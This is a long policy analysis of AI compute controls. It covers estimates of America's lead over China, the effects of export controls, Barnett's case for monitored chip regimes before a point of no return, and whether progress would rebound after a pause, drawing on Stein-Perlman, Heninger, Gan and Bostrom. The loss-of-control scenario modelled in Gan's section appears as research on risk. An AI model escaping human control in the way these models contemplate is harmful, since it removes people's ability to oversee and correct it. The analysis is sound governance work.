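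ChinaTalk's figures can at least be used to estimate how far a shortage of compute sets developers back. If the American laboratories' 16-fold advantage gives them a 13-month lead when nobody copies anything, each of its four doublings adds about three months. Export controls would then account for about three months of the lead if they have halved the compute that Chinese developers can use, and six or seven months if they have cut it to a quarter. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, from November 2025, put the American advantage at tenfold and the resulting lead at one to two years. By ChinaTalk's figures, a tenfold advantage would give a lead of about 11 months.

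We don't know how much compute the controls have taken away. American companies have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres and Chinese companies have spent far less, so some of the gap would exist without any controls. Chinese developers have also got around the controls. Sastry and colleagues mention smuggling, uncontrolled chips and renting from foreign cloud providers. ChinaTalk's 16× figure already includes compute that Chinese laboratories rent abroad.

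Controls could also weaken over time because they give China a stronger reason to make its own chips. In 2023, a Huawei phone was found to contain a fairly advanced chip made in China, which some people took as a sign that this was happening. Others replied that China had been working towards independence long before the controls began in October 2022. Astral Codex Ten says China expects to need about ten years to catch up in chip production. If so, export controls could last longer than a fixed cap on training would if methods improved 3× a year, because better methods help both the US and China and don't change the ratio between them.

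ChinaTalk uses the same figures to examine what would happen if the US restricted its own companies, for example by limiting their compute or their use of AI to automate research. It concludes that the US would lose part of its lead but probably not all of it, so it could regulate without waiting for an agreement with China. Each step in capability takes several times more compute than the last, so a company that gives up a large share of its compute falls behind less than one might expect.

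If Larsen and Dean's cap applied to American companies alone, the 4.3-fold cut would reduce their 16× advantage to about 3.7×, and their lead from 13 months to about six, assuming Chinese companies kept spending the same share of their compute on research. How much of that lead remains depends on how much distillation helps. If it always recovers half the lead, the US would still be about three months ahead. If it always recovers the 6.5 months in ChinaTalk's figures, the lead would eventually disappear. Half seems more plausible, since a follower has less to copy when the leader is only slightly ahead. The two months ChinaTalk adds for unreleased American models would also lengthen the lead, but a lead of a few months leaves little room for error.

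Amodei has argued that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, or Chinese projects will overtake them. Qian accepts in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that a lead matters, but when she asked people in Washington how large it had to be, none had a clear answer. She thinks the objection to slowing down is partly psychological. Chinese models have consistently tested behind American ones, yet many people still describe China as catching up or possibly winning, often because of advantages that have little to do with frontier models. Unless policymakers specify how large a lead is enough, they can postpone a control indefinitely by saying the US must get further ahead first.

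### Whether governments could still impose a control later

Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that a government that decides no control is worthwhile yet, but wants to keep the option, could lose it without noticing. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded and Soares leads, and takes the possibility of human extinction seriously. His argument also applies to governments with milder worries, because slowing or redirecting AI development requires much of the same monitoring as stopping it.

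The system he has in mind would ban training above a compute threshold, move all but small clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, and let countries check each other's compliance. People could continue to use existing models. He divides the ways of losing this option into four groups:

- Chips spread too widely, or nobody can trust the devices that monitor them.
- Dangerous models no longer need a large cluster, because of better methods or because developers can split training across many sites.
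- Somebody trains a dangerous model before the ban.
- Politics gets in the way, for example because voters depend on AI or rival countries refuse inspections.

The timing matters most for dangerous models. A handful of GPUs can run a model that took 10,000 or more to train. The parameters of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Training also leaves many copies on different machines, and a company couldn't prove that it had deleted them all. Once a dangerous model existed, governments would have to watch every small cluster that could run it. Barnett therefore wants any ban to start before there is a dangerous model or a model that could help to build one.

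He considers better methods almost impossible to reverse, because nobody can make researchers forget them. Chips that have spread around the world are hard but not impossible to round up. Political obstacles, such as refusals to accept inspections, can disappear if leaders are frightened enough. The US and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites under the START treaties despite their distrust.

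The hardware part of this window doesn't seem close to closing. Barnett himself says that most AI computing power is still in relatively few large data centres and that a few factories make nearly all the advanced chips. The window for methods is narrowing faster. According to the introduction to Heim's interview, compute controls had "a decade or two" before dangerous training might be possible on a home computer. In the earlier example, eight H100s are enough after about ten years at 3× a year, but after only about six at 6×.

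This is why Barnett thinks that a restraint lasting more than a few months would need some restrictions on research that makes AI more capable in general or makes training easier to split up. Governments might keep track of the relevant researchers and interview them regularly, which would be more feasible if, as he argues, only a fairly small number of people can advance the frontier. But researchers could move to a country that didn't take part, and a government might refuse to let foreigners inspect its secret programmes even if it was following the rules. Interviews would also achieve little if AI systems could do the research.

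Research restrictions would also need the distinction that Larsen and Dean struggled to define. A study of how to run models on cheaper hardware might help both hospitals and someone trying to evade a cap. Some mistakes are tolerable under their proposal, since misclassifying a project only shifts a company's percentages. Under a ban, a mistake could stop useful research or allow the dangerous method.

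Barnett concedes that nobody knows where the points of no return are, and argues that governments should therefore act early. Uncertainty is a good reason to take cheap precautions, but it doesn't by itself justify expensive ones. Most of the steps he recommends taking now are fairly cheap. Governments would track chips, require new ones to report their location, limit exports of chipmaking equipment, fund research on monitoring and get more information from AI companies. The research restrictions would come later, if governments decided to halt development.

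The direct costs of a control depend heavily on its form. A threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP affects almost nobody, because renting that much compute would cost about $100 million, according to Sastry and colleagues. A production quota would raise prices for everyone, and most of all for people who already struggle to afford compute. It would also discourage companies from building factories, so supply might take years to recover after the quota ended. A compute reserve would do less damage to supply because it would keep buying chips, but the chips would lose value in storage. A long cap would also delay any benefits of more capable systems, such as new medicines, and none of the delay forecasts include that loss.

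Another objection is that a compute control gives power to whoever runs it. Sastry and colleagues point out that societies rarely let officials set the pace of an entire field, and that large companies might persuade those officials to keep smaller rivals out. Hackers could also gain access to a remote switch that disables chips. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, support preparing for a slowdown but aren't certain that a slowdown would do more good than harm. One of their conditions for any measure is that it shouldn't create a regulatory system that is easy to misuse, for instance by concentrating power in a few companies.

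Barnett's own recommendations show how hard that condition is to meet. He would limit small buyers' direct purchases of AI chips and encourage them to rent from large data centres, because a government can monitor those more easily. But Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate the rental market outside China, and each also develops or invests in AI models. A start-up would then depend on a competitor for its compute.

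Sastry and colleagues recommend several safeguards, including a review of every threshold at least once a year, a right to challenge decisions in court and an exemption for small-scale computing. The exemption would protect most people's privacy and keep the regulator's job manageable, but it would become harder to maintain as training methods improved. If a dangerous model took only eight H100s to train, a government would have to start monitoring small computers or accept that the control no longer worked.

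## Judging whether progress would jump when a control ends

Officials may end a compute control deliberately, or lose the power to enforce it. If AI then progresses faster than it would have without the control, the result is a rebound, and this possibility is the main objection to compute controls. The full argument has six steps:

1. A control stops developers from training models as large as they otherwise would.
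2. Meanwhile, manufacturers make more and better chips, and researchers find better methods.
3. The control ends.
4. Developers put everything that has piled up into much larger training runs.
5. Capabilities rise to about where they would have been anyway, but in months instead of years.
6. Safety researchers get less time with each generation of models, and everybody else gets less time to adapt.

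Someone can accept the first five steps and still support a control, because the harm in the sixth step might not outweigh the good done by the extra time.

### How the control ends

In AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, Stein-Perlman argues that a limit on training compute leads to rapid progress later only if two conditions hold. First, the limit ends suddenly or developers find a way around it. Second, developers can then return to roughly the path they would have been on without the limit. If a limit is permanent and nobody can evade it, what developers would do without it doesn't matter.

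A limit could end suddenly if the law imposing it expired, a court struck the law down, or a government repealed it after a rival country's breakthrough. Stein-Perlman thinks a sudden end is plausible but far from inevitable.

Jeffrey Heninger is more doubtful in AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*. Governments find it easier to pass rules than to repeal them, and the coalition that won a temporary ban will still be there when the ban comes up for renewal. In 1974, for example, the US National Academy of Sciences called a temporary halt to experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Strict guidelines replaced the halt a year later, and the rules are still tighter than before the halt.

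AI policies don't always last long. The 2023 US executive order that set reporting thresholds lasted only about 15 months, although an order is much easier to cancel than a law.

Evasion can cause a jump while an agreement is still in force. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that agree to stop improving their best AI, one of which starts six months behind. If that country cheats from the beginning, it needs 12 months to reach the other's frozen level. If it starts cheating after two years, it needs only 5.7 months, because compute has kept doubling every six months and the secret project can use more of it. The other country then has about half as long to notice and respond, so deterring cheating takes more monitoring. Under Gan's assumptions, monitoring stops being worth its cost after about 19 months, or about 32 if it costs half as much. These numbers are illustrative,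 but the model shows how accumulated compute can weaken an agreement long before anyone decides to end it.

### Whether developers could catch up

Stein-Perlman compares two simple models of what happens when a control ends. In one, developers return at once to the path they would have been on. In the other, they resume at the old rate from where they stopped. He thinks the truth is between the two but doesn't know where. The table shows when a capability would arrive under each model if a two-year pause started today.

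| Arrival without a pause | Full catch-up | Half the lost progress recovered at once | Old rate resumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
| Year 3 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |

If progress fully catches up after a two-year pause, the pause doesn't delay anything that was more than two years away when it began. If progress instead resumes at its old rate, there is no rebound and the pause delays everything by two years.

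AI progress is unlikely to catch up fully after a pause, because a pause interrupts some of the ways that earlier progress helps later progress. A training run of 10²⁸ FLOP will probably go better if the developer did one of 10²⁷ a year earlier. New models also bring in revenue and investment, attract staff, speed up research, and generate data about how people use them.

Some controls interrupt AI development more than others. Under a cap on training runs, companies could still sell their existing models, collect data from users and use AI tools in their research. They would mainly miss the experience of training larger models. They would lose much more under a ban on all AI development. A pause would also have an effect in the other direction, because it would postpone alarming new capabilities that might have led the public or governments to slow AI down.

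Stein-Perlman asks how much weaker GPT-4 would have been if somebody had trained a model of that size in 2018. If methods improved by 3× a year, four years of research made training about 81 times more efficient. With 2018 methods, GPT-4's 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP would have achieved only what about 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP achieved in 2022. So developers who come out of a pause with plenty of chips but no new methods would still be well short of where they would have been without the pause.

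### How much compute piles up in two years

The backlog is the largest training run that developers could manage when the pause ends, divided by the largest they could manage when it began. If that limit grows by a factor of a each year, the backlog after T years is:

backlog = aᵀ

Suppose the limit normally grows 5× a year, slightly faster than the recent 4× growth of the largest runs. If investment continues as usual, the backlog after two years is 25×. If investment stops growing and developers gain only about 1.3× a year from falling computing prices, the backlog is about 1.7×. The middle row of the table uses Epoch AI's estimate of the growth in OpenAI's stock of compute.

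| During the pause | Yearly growth | Backlog after two years | Time to grow that much at the usual 5× |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment grows as usual | 5× | 25× | 24 months |
| Investment grows more slowly | 2.2× | 4.8× | 12 months |
| Only price-performance improves | 1.3× | 1.7× | 4 months |

By the same calculation, a six-week delay like the one Anthropic announced builds a backlog of only 1.2×, even if investment continues as usual.

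*Against “argument from overhang risk”* predicts that a pause would reduce investment in chips, research and supporting tools, which would make a small backlog more likely. Commenters replied that Nvidia also sells chips for video games, that customers would keep using existing AI models, and that chipmakers' commitments would keep research spending up for a few years. The commenters are probably closer to the truth for a two-year cap on training runs. Final training runs use a small share of AI companies' compute, so companies would still have reasons to buy chips. They would have much less reason to buy them under a ten-year ban on all AI development.

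One commenter estimated that developers could do a training run 32,000 times larger after three years. The commenter multiplied 64× from three new generations of Nvidia's gaming chips, each four times faster, by at least 64× from better methods and 8× from budgets that doubled every year. But the chips in the example, the RTX 3090 and 4090, came out two years apart, so three generations would take about six years. If price-performance improves 1.3× a year and methods improve 3× a year, the total after three years is about 475×, even with the commenter's 8× for budgets.

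Better methods may not pile up under a cap on training runs, because developers can use them straight away in models below the cap. Capabilities would then rise during the pause. The capability formula in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives a rough estimate of this effect. With its central values, better methods add 0.297 to capability each year, and 5× growth in compute adds 0.27, so around half of two years' progress would arrive gradually during the pause. Releasing the 25-fold backlog would add about 11 months of ordinary progress, and releasing the 1.7-fold backlog would add about two months. The estimate of how much compute contributes is very uncertain, and methods that help only in large models would still pile up.

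Developers also couldn't use a 25-fold backlog immediately. They would have to connect the chips, fix problems that appear only at larger scale, and then train the model, which might take months.

### Lifting the control gradually

A government can spread a rebound out by raising the limit in stages. Let r be the yearly growth it allows in the largest run, and let a again be the growth that developers could manage. The backlog is gone after:

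t = ln(backlog) / ln(r/a)

Starting from a 25-fold backlog with a at 5, the results are:

| Yearly growth allowed | Time until the backlog is gone | Speed of progress meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | As fast as developers can use it | A jump worth about 11 months |
| 25× | 2 years | About 50% faster than usual |
| 10× | 4.6 years | About 20% faster than usual |
| 5× | Never | As usual |

The speeds in the last column include normal progress in methods. Letting the limit rise 10× a year would turn the jump into a modest acceleration, but only if the government could enforce the limit for another four and a half years. In that time, developers might evade it or politicians might repeal it. Stein-Perlman advises governments to plan what will replace a ceiling before they introduce one. The replacement could be a gradually rising ceiling or safety audits of large training runs.

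Some policies let much less unused compute build up. If a government delays a chip factory by five years, the chips the factory would have made in that time don't exist, so developers can't use them all at once when the delay ends.

### Looking for rebounds in other technologies

If rebounds were common, we should find examples in other technologies. Heninger searched a database with 135 entries, mostly records of cost and production over time, and 21 case studies of technological progress. In several hundred graphs, he looked for a clear trend followed by a pause and then rapid growth. He counted this pattern as a rebound only if the pause had an outside cause, such as a war or a ban, and the later growth came from an input that had kept improving during the pause, as chips might for AI.

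The closest match was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939 with the Second World War and didn't properly resume until 1963, when a jet-powered car broke the record. Engineers had developed jet engines for aircraft during the gap, but the engines became widely available to private buyers only after 1958. Speeds rose extremely quickly for two years after the 1963 record, but didn't quite reach the old trend.

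Growth in the capacity of optical cables paused because of the technology itself, although on a graph the later growth looked even more like a rebound. The next generation of cables needed three changes to work together, while most earlier generations had needed one. Particle accelerators also went through slow and fast periods as engineers exhausted one design and moved to another. Heninger couldn't find comparable cost data for alcohol, which the US banned from 1920 to 1933. Americans drank less after Prohibition than before it, which doesn't suggest alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper.

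He also points out that people don't expect rebounds elsewhere. Advocates of nuclear power think looser regulation could make reactors ten times cheaper to build. If they expected costs to return to the mid-1960s trend, they would predict a millionfold fall.

Heninger concludes that there are no good examples of rebounds in other technologies. He considers a rebound possible for AI, but thinks progress would more likely resume at a similar or slower rate. A ban would drive away investors and staff, and would reduce demand for the chips that are supposed to accumulate during it.

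Heninger's search is less conclusive than the number of graphs suggests. The relevant cases are those in which something outside a technology interrupted it while an important input kept improving, and he doesn't say how many there were. The land speed record is the only clear one he describes, and it did rebound, so a reader could fairly treat his evidence as one rebound in one relevant case.

AI might also rebound more easily than most technologies. Heninger notes that racing cars create almost none of the demand for jet engines, so a pause in racing didn't slow engine development. AI creates much of the demand for its chips, but under a cap on training, companies would still buy them to run existing models. AI companies also have far more money than the builders of record-breaking cars, who spent tens of millions of dollars at most, so they could put the chips to use much sooner.

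### When a pause lowers risk despite a rebound

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models a pause that developers partly make up for afterwards. The model covers the period from when AI can do all of a laboratory's software engineering to when it surpasses top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months, with a 75% chance that humans permanently lose control of AI. Both figures are judgements from an example by the AI Futures Project, so the results are illustrations of how a pause might work, not forecasts.

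The speed of progress in the model is:

speed = φ × √(compute used for research)

Here φ measures how much the current AI helps with research, and rises tenfold over the period. Compute doubles every six months, including during a pause. After a year's pause, the laboratory therefore has four times as much compute and starts off twice as fast as it would have without the pause. If the pause comes at the start, the laboratory covers the 18-month path in about 11 months and finishes 5.2 months late. It makes up nearly seven of the 12 months, so the model's result falls between Stein-Perlman's two extremes.

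Gan distinguishes two risks. Operating a model adds risk every month that people use it, and training a stronger model adds risk with every gain in capability.

If safety research achieves nothing, a 12-month pause at the start still lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 70%. Waiting adds little risk because the first model isn't very dangerous, and the laboratory later spends less time operating each of the more dangerous ones. Under the same assumption, a pause that starts after month 12.8 raises the overall risk, because the laboratory spends the year with a model that is already dangerous.

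The benefit of an early pause depends on the assumption that the monthly risk from training is proportional to its speed. If the laboratory goes twice as fast, the monthly risk doubles but lasts half as long, so the total is unchanged. This assumption leaves out the main worry about a rebound, that rushing makes each step more dangerous. Gan acknowledges that faster catch-up could add risk in that case.

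In the model, the laboratory passes each level of capability between 1.35 and 2 times as fast after the early pause as it would have without the pause. If the monthly risk from training grew with the square of that speed, the pause would raise the chance of catastrophe from 75% to at least 76.7%.

The same assumption matters in broader work on technology and existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) argue that stagnation isn't safe once a dangerous technology exists. Growth can bring protective technology sooner and make societies more willing to pay for safety, so the safest growth rate is typically above zero and may be high. In an earlier draft, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) add that faster progress shortens the time spent at each level of technology, which is also why Gan's early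 pause helps.

Bringing dangerous experiments forward doesn't change their total risk unless the risk is "strictly convex in the rate of experimentation", as quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a commentary on the work. This means faster growth adds risk if running twice as many experiments in a month more than doubles that month's danger. Nobody has measured whether this is true of AI.

In Gan's model, the rebound affects the outcome much less than the productivity of safety research, which nobody has measured either. If safety research is as productive as the AI Futures Project's judgements imply, a year-long pause near the start that moves research compute into safety leaves a 20% chance of catastrophe, even though the laboratory speeds up afterwards.

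Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, favours a later pause. He asks what would be best for people alive now, many of whom might die of ageing or disease while waiting for advanced AI to produce cures. For many of the parameter values he tries, the best plan is to reach AGI quickly and then wait a few months or years before deploying it widely. This is because he assumes safety research will be most productive just after researchers get access to the real system.

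In Gan's model, a later pause is also better under similar assumptions. If safety research becomes three times as productive over the 18 months and half of what researchers learn early on stops being useful, the best time to start a 12-month pause moves from the beginning to month 9.2.

A short pause also limits the backlog, since six months of growth at 5× a year is only about 2.2×. Bostrom lists a compute or algorithm overhang among the ways pauses can backfire. In the extreme case, a pause lasts until dangerous AI can run on consumer hardware, and nobody can control it. He doesn't estimate how likely any of this is.

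### Whether a pause would do harm or just help less

Even a modest rebound would make a pause less helpful than hoped. Chip production figures and developers' past success at enlarging their training runs would give a rough idea of how much less. In Gan's example, the pause still delays progress by 5.2 months, though that is less than the full year some might expect.

Whether a pause would do harm depends partly on how much the lost time is worth. In Gan's example, an early pause adds 12 months at the start and takes about seven from the later period. If speed itself adds no danger, the pause would be harmful only if a month of work in the later period were worth more than about 1.8 months during the pause. A reader of Hadshar and Lintz's post guessed ten months, which is well above that threshold. Testing this would require comparing how much safety researchers learn in a month from weaker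 and stronger models. Evidence that speed itself is dangerous would be serious failures rising faster than the pace of development.

*Against “argument from overhang risk”* argues that a rebound is unlikely to be fast enough to do net harm. Many people who worry about rebounds already expect the final stage before superhuman AI to last only a couple of years. A rebound would shorten that stage substantially only if developers used up the backlog within months, but some of the work must be done in sequence. And if superhuman AI would otherwise have arrived during the pause, the pause clearly buys time.

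A commenter on that post raised a different possible harm. While a cap stops the leaders from training larger models, smaller companies can learn what the leaders know, so more companies might race when the cap ends. This could happen even if the compute backlog were small. Regulators could check for it during the cap by measuring whether the gap between developers was closing.
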